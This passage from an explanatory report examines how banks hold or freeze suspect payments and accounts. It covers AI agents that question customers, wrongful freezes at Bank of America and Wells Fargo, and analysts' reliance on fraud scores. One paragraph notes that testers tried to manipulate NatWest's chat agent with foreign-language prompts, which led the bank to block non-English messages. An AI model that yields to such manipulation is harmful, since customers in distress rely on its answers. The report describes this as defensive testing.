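| Unauthorised | 35 | 2 | 33 |
| Scam | 35 | 33 | 2 |
| Share that are fraud | 7% | 3.7% | 65% |

If the customer answers yes, the payment is almost certainly not unauthorised, but the probability of a scam stays at about 3.5 per cent. The total probability of fraud, 3.7 per cent, is just below the 3.8 per cent threshold for holding a £500 payment in the earlier example. If a hold still costs £20, the threshold for a £5,000 payment is only about 0.4 per cent, so the bank should keep that payment on hold and ask more questions.

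A customer's denial that they made a payment is much stronger evidence of fraud, though about a third of denials would come from honest customers who forgot a purchase or didn't recognise the merchant's name. The bank can safely cancel the payment, because the customer says they didn't make it. Before freezing the account, the bank should show the customer more details and ask again.

To check for a scam, the bank needs to ask why the customer is paying. An agent might ask how the customer found the investment, whether anyone else is on the phone, or whether someone has told them how to answer the bank's questions. A language model is better suited to this than a button the customer presses, because it can detect the warning sign in a reply such as "yes, your colleague told me to send it".

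Scammers prepare their victims for questions about suspected fraud, and some coach them during the call. Goldstein and Sattar suggest that changes in a person's volume or speech pattern may reveal the coaching, but they describe this work as still in progress. An AI caller that asks every customer the same questions in the same order would be easy to prepare for.

If a customer's answers remain worrying, an employee should take over before the bank releases the money. Nationwide already lets customers discuss a doubtful payment with trained staff. It estimates that this prevents £300,000 of scam losses a month, and it promises to refund customers, subject to its terms, if staff clear a payment that turns out to be a scam. This promise gives Nationwide a reason to take the conversation seriously. Banks could offer the same guarantee when an AI agent approves a payment.

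British banks sometimes have to question customers about payments. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5785722*, a decision on a complaint against NatWest, the ombudsman expected the bank to make additional checks before some payments, but wasn't persuaded that this customer's payments should have looked suspicious.

### When nobody answers

A customer's failure to reply is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose the probability of an account takeover is 5 per cent, and half of innocent customers don't reply within an hour. Takeover victims might reply less often, because some have lost control of their phone or email. If 70 per cent of them don't reply within the hour, a missing reply raises the probability of a takeover only to 6.9 per cent. In the Friday night example, an immediate freeze was cheaper than a lapsing hold only when that probability was above about 8 per cent.

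If a customer doesn't reply, the bank should keep the existing hold, try another channel and pass the case to an analyst if the sum is large. It shouldn't turn the hold into a freeze just because the customer was asleep or didn't answer an unknown number. If the hold expires without a reply, cancelling the payment is usually safer than sending it, though cancelling can still do harm, for example if the payment was a house deposit due that day.

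When software counts its attempts to contact a customer, it has to distinguish a message that never reached the phone from one the customer read and ignored. It also shouldn't count ten unanswered calls from the same unknown number as ten separate pieces of evidence. Repeated calls may even persuade a careful customer that the caller is a criminal.

### Agents that make the call

At least one company sells an AI agent that carries out the whole confirmation process. Gradient Labs' *Transaction monitoring* describes an agent that checks the amount, the other party and the payment reference of a flagged transaction. If the purpose of the payment or the source of the money is unclear, the agent contacts the customer, verifies their identity and asks. It compares the payment with the customer's usual behaviour, accepts or rejects it with written reasons, and closes the case. The company advertises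 that the agent does this before the case reaches a human.

This is direct evidence that such a product is on sale. The agent can reject a payment, which amounts to a restriction without prior review. The description doesn't cover what the agent does if nobody answers, or how a bank can limit its decisions. The written reasons may help a reviewer later, but Sharma's experiment showed that an agent can explain a wrong verdict coherently.

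Gradient Labs launched its outbound agent in February 2026. According to its press release (Gradient Labs, 2026), the agent contacts people by text, email and voice, then closes cases or hands them off. The release names several financial companies that use the firm's older agent to handle queries from customers, with satisfaction scores of up to 98 per cent, but it gives no results for fraud calls and names no bank that uses the new agent for them.

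Gradient Labs reports that its voice technology handles more than 100,000 calls a month for lenders, so it does work at scale. But a borrower who is behind on a loan probably expects a call, while a fraud call comes without warning and resembles a scam. Before buying such an agent, a bank would need to know how many customers answer, how many believe the call is genuine, and how often the agent releases a fraudulent payment, but no vendor has published these figures.

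### NatWest's triage agent

The evidence is better for agents that help customers who contact the bank themselves. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NatWest that questions customers in a chat and sorts their reports into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. Fraud here means a payment the customer didn't authorise, while a dispute might concern goods that never arrived. The agent doesn't restrict accounts, but the category it chooses determines which team takes the case.

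The chat agent's instructions set out its role, how to behave, which questions to ask in what order, and what it must never do. Another agent monitors the chat for signs that it should end, for example if the customer wants to stop or seems vulnerable, and directs the customer to a better channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. Filters check messages in both directions for manipulation, invented facts and other unsafe content.

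NatWest had no labelled chats to test the agent on, so the researchers built simulated customers. For each past case, they gave a language model the transcript of the original phone call, the customer's characteristics and the transaction details, and told it to play that customer. The agent then questioned about 3,000 of these simulated customers, and the researchers compared the categories it assigned with those in the bank's records.

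The reported gains are relative to the old automated phone menu. GPT-5 had the largest gain, 30.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 3 had the smallest, 20 per cent. The margins of error for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro overlap, so the test doesn't clearly show which of the three is best.

It is hard to say how good the agent is without knowing the menu's accuracy. If the menu sorted 60 per cent of cases correctly, a gain of 30.6 per cent would bring the agent to 78 per cent if the gain is relative, or 91 per cent if it is in percentage points. Customers sent to the wrong queue lose time while fraudsters move the stolen money to other accounts.

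The gain was much smaller, averaging 16 per cent, when the bank's own experts tested the agent over three rounds. This figure may be closer to what customers would experience, because a simulated customer draws on a full transcript and may describe the problem more clearly than a frightened person typing on a phone. But the experts knew the bank's categories, so their results could also be too favourable.

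The experts answered yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the agent followed the rules and whether it showed empathy. Scores for compliance, satisfaction and the closing summary exceeded 75 to 80 per cent, so a sizeable minority of conversations may still have fallen short. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate conversations. It agreed with people 79 to 92 per cent of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60 per cent of the time on empathy and frustration. Two raters who each flipped a coin would agree half the time. The bank therefore can't rely on GPT-4.1 to find the conversations that upset customers, and Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases.

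Hand-offs worked well in testing, with precision and recall above 90 per cent. Recall is the share of necessary hand-offs that the software makes, so it could still miss nearly 100 of every 1,000 customers who need one. The test also used set trigger phrases, which may be clearer than anything a real customer says.

This agent may not be live. Atreya and colleagues call it "deployed" but also discuss what production use might require, and they report no results from real customers. In early 2026, NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* still described fraud reporting through an AI agent in Cora, the bank's chat assistant, as a future service. The group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI* mentions a trial of an agent that answers questions about spending, but no fraud agent.

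By 31 July, some version of the agent was probably live. In NatWest Group's *Q2 2026 Results Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Paul Thwaite lists fraud among the bank's uses of AI and says that customers can resolve cases through natural conversations with Cora. The live version may well come from the same research, but the bank hasn't said whether it is the agent in the study, how many customers use it or how often it is right.

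### Customers an agent may fail

A conversation about suspected fraud is hard for someone who is ill, grieving, confused or under a scammer's influence. Some of these customers will answer the agent confidently, so they are difficult to identify from their words alone. A bank can lower the risk of missing them by transferring customers to a human employee when its records already show a need for support, without waiting for a sign in the chat.

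Customers should also be able to choose to speak to a person. When NatWest announced its work with OpenAI in March 2025, most of its customers preferred to report suspected fraud by phone, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and the bank hoped to change that. A chat agent that makes the phone number hard to find would be a poor substitute for a person when a customer has just lost their savings.

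Friends and relatives can help protect customers from scams. Monzo lets customers nominate someone who must approve large transfers. Cecilie Fjellhøy, who lost nearly £200,000 to a romance scam and advised Starling on its agent, argues that a bank is often better placed to intervene, because an intervention by friends or family can strengthen the scammer's hold on the victim. Involving them could help some victims and harm others, and a nominated relative may sometimes be the person taking the money.

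An agent's questions to a customer also create a record. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts and review decisions may affect lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. If an agent flags an elderly customer's transfer, accepts a brief yes as confirmation and releases the money, the log could show that the bank suspected a scam but did little about it.

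NatWest's agent blocks messages that aren't in English, partly because testers used foreign-language prompts to try to manipulate it. It is unclear from the study whether blocked messages are handed off to a human. If they aren't, a customer who panics and writes in Polish could be left without help when they most need it.

Voice agents may also misunderstand regional accents. Faridi (2026) reports in *NatWest And Nvidia Enhance AI Spending Tools To Improve UX* that NatWest is working with the chip company Nvidia so that its spending assistant can understand more British accents. Mishearing a customer can do more harm on a fraud call than in a spending query, where it may produce the wrong grocery total. If the agent asks whether the customer made a payment and hears "I did" instead of "I didn't", the bank could release stolen money. The agent should repeat the answer and ask the customer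 to confirm it, preferably in the app.

### When the bank may not say why

Sometimes a bank can't tell a customer why it has restricted their account, because laws against "tipping off" stop banks from alerting suspected criminals to an investigation. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for people in banks and other regulated businesses to reveal that someone has reported suspected money laundering, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction as suspicious.

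These laws matter most for suspected mule accounts. They still allow a bank to ask whether a customer made a card payment, or to explain that it has held a transfer because the payee is new, so they don't justify vague answers in such ordinary cases.

An AI agent makes it harder to keep an investigation secret because customers can question it for as long as they like. Someone with a frozen account might ask whether the bank has contacted the police, then rephrase the question 20 times. Gradient Labs' *Introducing our voice agent* says the company's guardrails prevent its agent from revealing anything that could compromise an investigation, but it gives no test results. A safer design gives the agent that talks to customers no access to any record of a report. That agent must also avoid guessing, since it could falsely assure a customer that nobody is investigating.

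If the agent explains every freeze except those that follow a report of suspected money laundering, a criminal can infer from a missing explanation that the bank has filed a report. The bank can avoid this by using the same wording for every freeze that might involve money laundering, but innocent customers then get the same uninformative answer as criminals. This can conflict with a customer's legal right to an explanation of an automated decision.

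The agent can still tell the customer, without giving the reason for the freeze, which accounts it covers, which documents the bank wants and when the bank will next be in touch. It can also take a complaint and pass an urgent request for rent or food money to an employee with the authority to release some of the funds.

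## What wrongful restrictions cost customers

The most detailed public records of wrongful restrictions are two American consent orders, against Bank of America and Wells Fargo. In a consent order, a regulator sets out its findings and the company agrees to pay and to change its conduct. Neither bank admitted or denied the findings, except for the facts that gave the regulator authority over it. Both cases predate AI agents and involved fairly simple software. Most of the harm came from what the banks let the software trigger and from how long customers then waited for their money.

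### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid debit cards. If a customer reported that money had been stolen from a card, the bank was legally required to investigate. Until late September 2020, it might compare the location of the withdrawal with the customer's usual spending, look at footage from the cash machine, or contact the customer.

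Reports of theft rose sharply that summer. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator that issued both orders, thieves were stealing from genuine claimants, but criminals who had obtained benefits were also reporting thefts that never happened (*Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*).

Bank of America introduced an automated filter with three indicators on 28 September 2020, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). If a customer's report met any of them, the bank refused the refund without further investigation and froze the customer's account. By 8 June 2021 it had rejected about 188,000 reports this way. That figure includes only customers the CFPB found were wrongly refused. The order doesn't give the number of correct refusals, so nobody can calculate the filter's precision from it.

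Every report of a disputed cash machine withdrawal from a Californian benefit card met one fraud indicator, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025). That indicator therefore couldn't separate real thefts from invented ones. Real thefts were plausible because a thief can copy a card's magnetic stripe and steal the PIN. The Californian cards had no security chip until July 2021, although the bank had been putting chips in its other consumer debit cards since 2014. The bank says its contract with the state didn't provide for chips.

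The CFPB found that the bank knew or should have known that the filter would sometimes be wrong. The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation in September 2020 that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" given the volume.

### A freeze that customers couldn't lift

The bank froze the money already in customers' accounts and rejected new benefit payments. Some customers went months without money. In California, the bank's letters refusing a refund mentioned suspicious activity but not the freeze. From December 2020, the bank sent a separate letter several days after a freeze, but some customers never received one.

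Between 4 October and 2 December 2020, a fault stopped the bank's system from freezing the accounts that the filter had flagged. When the bank noticed, it froze them all at once on about 17 December, except those belonging to customers who had an appeal pending or had already won one. Azuri Moon, a Californian claimant, had reported the theft of $1,800 on 23 October. The bank froze his account eight weeks later, based on the old result, and kept it frozen for 91 days.

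Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's benefits agency before the bank would lift a freeze. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or about two calls a minute for each employee in a 40-hour week. In August it answered and resolved 1 per cent of calls. The bank told the court that it thought the agency was better placed to check identities, but it hadn't told the agency of the freezes in advance. Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for customers whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

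On 18 March 2021 the bank began blocking accounts instead of freezing them, so customers could regain access by proving their identity to the bank itself. This was a large improvement for customers who knew about it and could get through on the phone. Candace Koole, whose account the bank had frozen for 77 days, learned only through her later lawsuit that the freeze had become a block. Her block lasted another 18 days, and Moon's another 28. Until June, the bank also kept refusing refunds based on the filter alone.

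An account can also stay frozen after the bank decides in the customer's favor. Lindsay McClure reported a withdrawal of $1,003 made more than 100 miles from where she was. In late January 2021 the bank accepted her claim and credited the money, but her account stayed frozen for another two weeks, so she couldn't spend it. Software that freezes an account because of a finding should be able to unfreeze it when the bank reverses that finding.

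McClure had $229 in the account when the bank froze it. Her benefits were about $660 every two weeks, which would come to roughly $2,600 over the 55-day freeze. The bank had already protected itself from a false claim by refusing the refund, so the freeze could protect only the benefits, and only if she had no right to them.

These accounts come from sworn statements by customers who are suing the bank. The court has allowed them to sue on behalf of others but hasn't ruled on whether the bank broke the law. People who lead a lawsuit may well have suffered more than most affected customers.

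### Refunds taken back

The bank also ran the filter on reports it had already investigated. For more than 11,000 Californian reports from April to September 2020, it reversed refunds that it had told customers were permanent. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the customer asked.

The filter left out facts that mattered in Kuang Ting Chong's case. A thief had withdrawn $1,000 from his account, about twice his typical withdrawal, in a city where Chong didn't usually use the card. The bank investigated and made his refund permanent on 2 September, but took the $1,000 back on 4 October. The reversal left his balance negative, so his next benefit payments went towards the debt. He got the money back in December, after he had sued.

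The CFPB classed these reversals as abusive, a separate violation from the freezes. A customer whose claim is still open can at least send more evidence, but Chong had no reason to think he needed any.

### The penalties and the ban

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. Both fines went to the government, and the bank had to compensate customers separately. It owed each wrongly refused customer the stolen money and a lump sum for the time without an account, and customers could apply for more with evidence of greater losses. The CFPB estimated that this compensation would total hundreds of millions of dollars.

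The order also forbade the bank to freeze an unemployment benefit card, or refuse a fraud report from its holder, based solely on an automated filter's result. The ban applies only to these cards, lets the bank use a filter alongside other evidence, and covers freezes but not blocks in its wording. Californian customers could also prove their identity directly to the bank, including at a branch.

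In *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021), the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued an injunction prohibiting the bank from considering its fraud filter's results at all when investigating refund claims from California cardholders. This goes further than a ban on "solely" automated decisions, which a bank can comply with by adding a second check that rarely changes anything.

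### Wells Fargo's two-week freezes

From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo used software to look for suspicious deposits, such as a cheque that might be fake. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the customer's whole account and any others they had there. Humans were involved in these freezes, because the software passed suspect accounts to employees for review.

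The freezes lasted at least two weeks on average, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo. They ended when the bank closed the accounts and returned the money, so customers also had to find another account. The bank is paying the more than one million affected customers over $160 million, or very roughly $160 each. The CFPB doesn't say how many of the deposits were fraudulent.

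Freezing an account makes less sense after a suspicious deposit than after an account takeover, which puts the whole balance at risk. Suppose a customer has $2,600 and pays in a suspicious cheque for $400. The bank can lose the $400 if the customer spends it before the cheque bounces, and a hold on the $400 prevents that. Freezing the other $2,600 helps only if more bad deposits are likely, or if the bank needs the money to cover an earlier loss.

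Wells Fargo later began holding single deposits instead of freezing whole accounts when it considered that sufficient. The order required the bank to use a restraint short of a full freeze on a suspicious deposit if that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still stop all payments into and out of an account when the circumstances justified it.

### Which orders still apply

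Most of these orders have ended. The OCC terminated its Bank of America order in June 2026 (Reg Report, *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement*, 2026; Hill, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, 2026). The CFPB's order against the bank runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it sooner. On 24 June 2026, the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* page listed no termination.

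Wells Fargo announced the end of its 2022 consent order with the CFPB on 28 January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo*. The order covered much more than account freezes. The CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* page lists a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion in redress, mostly for problems with car loans, mortgages and fees.

The CFPB ended a similar case against U.S. Bank, also over unemployment benefit cards, with its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025). The agency noted that the bank had paid its penalty and compensated customers, and it waived any alleged failure to comply with the rest of the order. NewsNation's *Trump’s CFPB scraps nearly 2 dozen orders on redlining, illegal fees* lists this among nearly two dozen orders the agency has dropped under President Trump.

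| Order | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB, Bank of America, July 2022 | $100 million | No termination listed in June 2026 |
| OCC, Bank of America, July 2022 | $125 million | Terminated June 2026 |
| CFPB, Wells Fargo, December 2022 | $1.7 billion for all the conduct | Terminated January 2025 |
| CFPB, U.S. Bank, December 2023 | $15 million | Terminated September 2025 |

Wells Fargo is no longer under an order requiring it to choose a less restrictive measure than a freeze. To stop a new round of freezes, a regulator would have to start a new case under the general ban on unfair practices. Ending the order doesn't refund the penalty or make the bank's past conduct lawful.

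The California lawsuit continued after the regulators settled. *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Bank of America asked the court to stop treating the case as a class action because of new evidence of benefit fraud. If many of the cardholders were criminals, the court might have to examine each claim separately, which the filter was meant to make unnecessary.

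### Thai shopkeepers and British complaints

The Thai suspensions of September 2025 affected people who had received stolen money merely by selling something. According to Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts*, many small retailers complained that banks had given them little or no warning or chance of redress, and that they couldn't make or receive payments. Even a hold on only the suspicious sum could have this effect, because a food stall may keep so little in its account that the hold ties up its whole balance and the next day's takings.

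Few of those who asked for their money got it back quickly. By mid-September more than 1,300 people had contacted the official anti-scam centre, according to The Nation, but only 300 had supplied the required name, identity card number, account number and bank name. About a tenth of those 300 had their accounts unlocked, or roughly 2 per cent of everyone who had asked. Officials said the rest of the 300 had accounts that behaved like mule accounts. The other thousand or so requests stalled because details were missing, and some of those people may not have known what to provide.

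Officials also described the affected accounts differently. A senior official at the digital economy ministry said that most of the transactions involved hundreds of thousands or millions of baht, but the central bank prioritized releasing merchants' accounts and those holding only 100 to 500 baht, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025). Investigators may have started with large thefts and followed the money until it reached small everyday payments.

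Thailand's central bank introduced three rounds of checks a day, each lasting no more than two hours, and banks agreed to notify customers on the night of a suspension. But when the country prepared tougher rules to take effect in August 2026, officials again told innocent customers to phone a hotline and prove their identity, according to Thairath. Customers who don't call may wait much longer.

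British customers also usually have to complain to get redress. The Financial Ombudsman Service can tell a bank to release money, pay interest or compensate a customer for distress. It considers whether the bank acted fairly, so an innocent customer may receive nothing if the bank had good reason for concern and checked promptly. A bank that left the case untouched for weeks is more likely to have to pay for the delay. The ombudsman's published decisions can't show how often banks wrongly freeze accounts, because many customers never complain and most complaints end before an ombudsman makes a final decision.

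### What customers lose

A freeze does the most harm when bills are due. Some Bank of America customers missed phone and utility payments and incurred late fees and interest on other accounts. Others faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car, according to the CFPB. Law360's *BofA Must Unfreeze Calif. Unemployment Benefits, Judge Told* reports that one customer told a court she had to break open her son's piggy bank to buy food, and that another described living in a car for a month after losing their housing.

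The harm from a wrongful restriction can jump when a payment falls due, rather than growing steadily with time. Someone with £1,000 in a frozen account might lose very little in the first three days and then miss the rent on the fourth, unless they have savings at another bank that they could use to pay it. Banks can't always see a customer's other accounts, but they can usually see that wages or benefits come into the frozen one and that rent leaves it on a fixed date.

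Businesses such as food stalls also lose sales when they can't accept transfers, because customers go elsewhere. Khaosod English reported that some vendors in the Thai province of Surin kept accepting QR code payments despite fearing an account freeze, because most of their customers no longer carried cash.

Customers also spend hours trying to reach their bank. From May to July 2020, Bank of America's prepaid card customers waited nearly two hours on average to speak to the only team that could take a fraud report by phone. Those in California couldn't file a report online or at a branch, and the team didn't work on Sundays, although the bank promised on its website to help at any hour. Moon spent about 11 hours on the phone over four days before he could report the theft. At $15 an hour, that time would be worth $165, about the same as Wells Fargo's average payment for a freeze of two weeks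 or more.

Lost trust is harder to measure in money. After the Thai suspensions, many merchants took more of their payments in cash, according to Thairath. This protected those payments from mistaken freezes but exposed them to theft. Customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen may also hesitate to report the next fraud. That would have been sensible for Bank of America's customers, since the bank froze their accounts in response to their reports of theft.

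### Who is wrongly flagged more often

Software can wrongly flag one group of innocent customers far more often than another, even if its alerts are equally reliable for both. This follows from the formula for precision. With a fraud rate b, a share r of frauds caught and a precision P, the false-positive rate is:

f = r · b/(1 − b) · (1 − P)/P

Suppose a bank has two groups of customers, A and B, with 100,000 people in each. In both groups, its software catches half of the fraudsters and 10 per cent of its alerts are correct. The only difference is that fraud is four times as common in group B.

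| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 500 | 2,000 |
| Fraudsters caught | 250 | 1,000 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 2,250 | 9,000 |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 9.2% |

An innocent customer in group B is four times as likely to face a restriction because other people in the group commit more fraud. The bank could apply a stricter threshold to group B, but it would miss more of the fraud there. As long as the two groups' fraud rates differ, the bank can't make precision, the share of frauds caught and the false-positive rate all equal across the groups unless its software is perfect.

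The difference in fraud rates may be smaller than it appears if the bank has recorded refused payments from group B as fraud without checking them.

Researchers at the fraud detection company Feedzai and their colleagues published the Bank Account Fraud datasets in 2022 to help others study such problems. Each of the six datasets contains a million synthetic applications to open an account, modelled on real ones. Five have deliberate imbalances, such as a higher fraud rate in one age group or fraud that is easier to detect in one group. A developer can train a model on them and compare how often it wrongly flags honest applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over. The datasets can help explain how a disparity arises, but they can't show how large it is at any bank today. They also cover only new applications, not restrictions on existing accounts.

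There is little evidence from real banks, and some of it concerns employees rather than software. According to NewsNation, the CFPB accused Citibank of discriminating against Armenian-American customers in another order it has since dropped. The agency said staff had treated credit card applicants as likely fraudsters because of their surnames.

The Bank of America case suggests that comparing error rates within one product can miss the main inequality. The bank used the filter only on its unemployment benefit cards, so everyone it wrongly refused was on benefits or had recently been. Even if the filter had made mistakes at the same rate for every age and ethnic group among the cardholders, it would not have applied to the bank's wealthier customers.

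Some customers can also get mistakes corrected more easily than others. Customers who knew a lawyer or could interest a journalist had a way around the benefits agency, while a Thai street vendor who doesn't know which details to provide may stay suspended. To know which customers its mistakes harm, a bank would need to measure both how often each group is flagged and how long it waits for release.

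### Weighing the harm against missed fraud

Missed fraud can harm one person far more than a mistaken freeze. Cecilie Fjellhøy lost nearly £200,000 to a romance scam, which equals the cost of about 670 mistaken freezes at an illustrative £300 each.

But mistaken restrictions are far more common. If the imaginary bank restricted every payment it flagged, each day it would prevent £400,000 of fraud but also stop 9,999 legitimate payments. The restrictions would therefore do more harm than good if each mistake cost more than about £40. A two-week freeze almost certainly costs more than that, because Wells Fargo's average payment of roughly $160 is well above £40.

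Rare but severe harms can account for most of the average cost of a mistaken freeze. If one mistaken freeze in 100 led to an eviction costing £10,000, evictions alone would add £100 to that average. A bank that estimated the average from a typical case would leave out this £100.

In its evidence to the court, Bank of America cited a California state auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent benefit claims by January 2021. Paying every report without question would have rewarded criminals, but investigating each one properly was difficult during the surge.

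The cost rule gives a rough test of whether refusing every flagged report could have been justified. Suppose each report concerned $1,000, and wrongly refusing one cost an honest customer that amount plus $300 in late fees and other harm. Refusing them all would then be cheaper only if more than 57 per cent were false. With 188,000 wrongful refusals, the filter would also have needed to stop about 244,000 false reports. The bank may have had evidence of fraud on that scale, but it would still have had a legal duty to investigate.

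The freezes are harder to defend than the refusals. A block would also have stopped a criminal who couldn't prove their identity, while giving honest customers a way to regain access. Some criminals have convincing stolen documents, so a block would probably have let more fraud through. But the bank adopted blocks after less than six months, which suggests it came to see that risk as acceptable.

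A similar comparison for today's systems would need figures that banks don't publish. These include the number of mistaken freezes, how long restrictions last, false-positive rates for different groups of customers at a working bank, the share of restrictions that banks lift without a complaint, and the number of customers who gave up trying to get their money back. Some of this information exists. The CFPB required Bank of America to record how long each wrongly refused customer's account stayed frozen or blocked, but those records aren't public.

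## Whether human review catches wrongful restrictions

According to the CFPB, Wells Fargo's software flagged suspect accounts for employees to review, but the bank still typically froze the customer's whole account. The freezes affected roughly 14,000 customers a month. The CFPB didn't report in its order how often employees cleared flagged accounts, so their reviews may have prevented many other freezes.

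Reviewers usually catch only the mistakes they are looking for. An employee who asks whether a deposit looks fraudulent can answer correctly and still freeze money unrelated to it. To avoid that, someone has to ask whether a smaller restriction would be enough.

### Why reviewers agree with the software

People who work with automated systems tend to rely too much on the output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The same could easily happen at a bank where confirming a freeze takes one click but lifting it requires a written explanation.

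Automation bias seems to be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. All four studies without the bias used experts on realistic tasks. Results from crowd workers may therefore overstate the problem among fraud analysts. Reviewers can also go back to ignoring the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

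Reviewers are more tempted to agree with the agent when they are short of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. This can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious mistake gets through.

Analysts may also expect more blame for releasing a fraudulent payment than for leaving a legitimate customer's account frozen. A fraudulent payment leaves a victim, a loss and a file with the analyst's name on it, while a wrongly frozen customer may just wait or give up. This would give analysts a reason to leave freezes in place, but the experiments with fraud analysts described below didn't test whether blame has this effect.

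### How many analysts it would take

Suppose a bank's software raises 40,000 alerts a day, about as many as the warnings Commonwealth Bank sends its customers daily. If analysts spend ten minutes on each alert, a day's alerts take about 6,700 hours to review, which requires some 950 analysts working seven productive hours each. Fraud continues at weekends, so if each analyst works five days a week, the bank has to employ more than 1,300.

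The number of alerts matters more than how a bank staffs its reviews. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* assumes that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert and has six productive hours a day. At that rate, reviewing the 255 daily alerts from a trained model would take 12 to 14 analysts, while reviewing the 533,000 from a set of simple rules would take about 30,000 analysts.

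Analysts also have to be at work when the alerts arrive. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated a queue in which a held payment went through automatically unless an analyst dealt with it within 30 minutes, or 60 at night. When the bank spread its analysts evenly over the day, 52 per cent of alerts expired without review. Scheduling more of the same total hours at the busiest times cut this to 2 per cent.

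With half the staff, 77 per cent of alerts expired even with well-planned shifts. A rule that raised fewer alerts as the queue grew cut that to 12 per cent. It also stopped 40 per cent of victims' money from leaving the account, compared with 24 per cent under the fixed rule. A short-staffed bank could therefore catch more fraud by raising fewer alerts. The exact figures depend on an assumed review time of about six minutes.

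Analysts in one experiment worked much faster than that, averaging 51 seconds a case. At that speed, about 80 analysts could review 40,000 alerts in a day.

### What analysts achieve in a minute

Two experiments from several years ago show what professional fraud analysts can catch in such quick reviews. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three analysts real payments to an online retailer. They chose payments that the retailer's fraud model had been uncertain about, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation listing the six factors that had influenced the score most.

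*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, which matched the actual rate among uncertain cases, and analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per case |
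|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| With the score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| With the score and an explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| With the score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| With the score and an explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

In the 2021 experiment, analysts worked faster with the score but were little more accurate than a coin toss. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. The later result is more relevant to a working bank, but each experiment had only three analysts. In both, the analysts worked with the data alone before they saw the score, so practice may explain part of any change.

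In 2022, the explanations slowed the analysts down without measurably improving their decisions. The analysts did about as well with deliberately irrelevant explanations, which cited details such as the last two digits of an internet address. They noticed that this information was poor but didn't refer more cases to a senior colleague.

Accuracy of 82 per cent is lower than the 85 per cent that approving every payment would have achieved. The cost of the errors is more informative. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud cost the retailer three times the payment's value and a wrongly declined payment 0.8 times its value. On those estimates, errors by analysts who saw the score cost 8.9 per cent of the possible revenue. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would have cost about 13 per cent and declining everything 20 per cent. The reviews were therefore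 worth having, even though they missed half the fraud.

Analysts also helped innocent customers. Of every 1,000 uncertain payments, 850 are legitimate. Analysts who saw the score would have wrongly declined about 100 of those, while software that declined every uncertain payment would have stopped all 850. Still, 58 per cent of the payments these analysts declined were legitimate.

Seeing the score also made analysts less likely to seek new evidence. Analysts can pass difficult cases to a senior analyst, who does more research or contacts the customer and is much more likely to get them right. Once analysts could see the score, they passed on 2.2 per cent of cases, down from 5.9 per cent. They felt more confident but caught no more fraud. The times in the table appear to include ten minutes for each case passed on. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case came from passing on fewer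 cases, and only six from deciding faster.

### Sending each case to the right person

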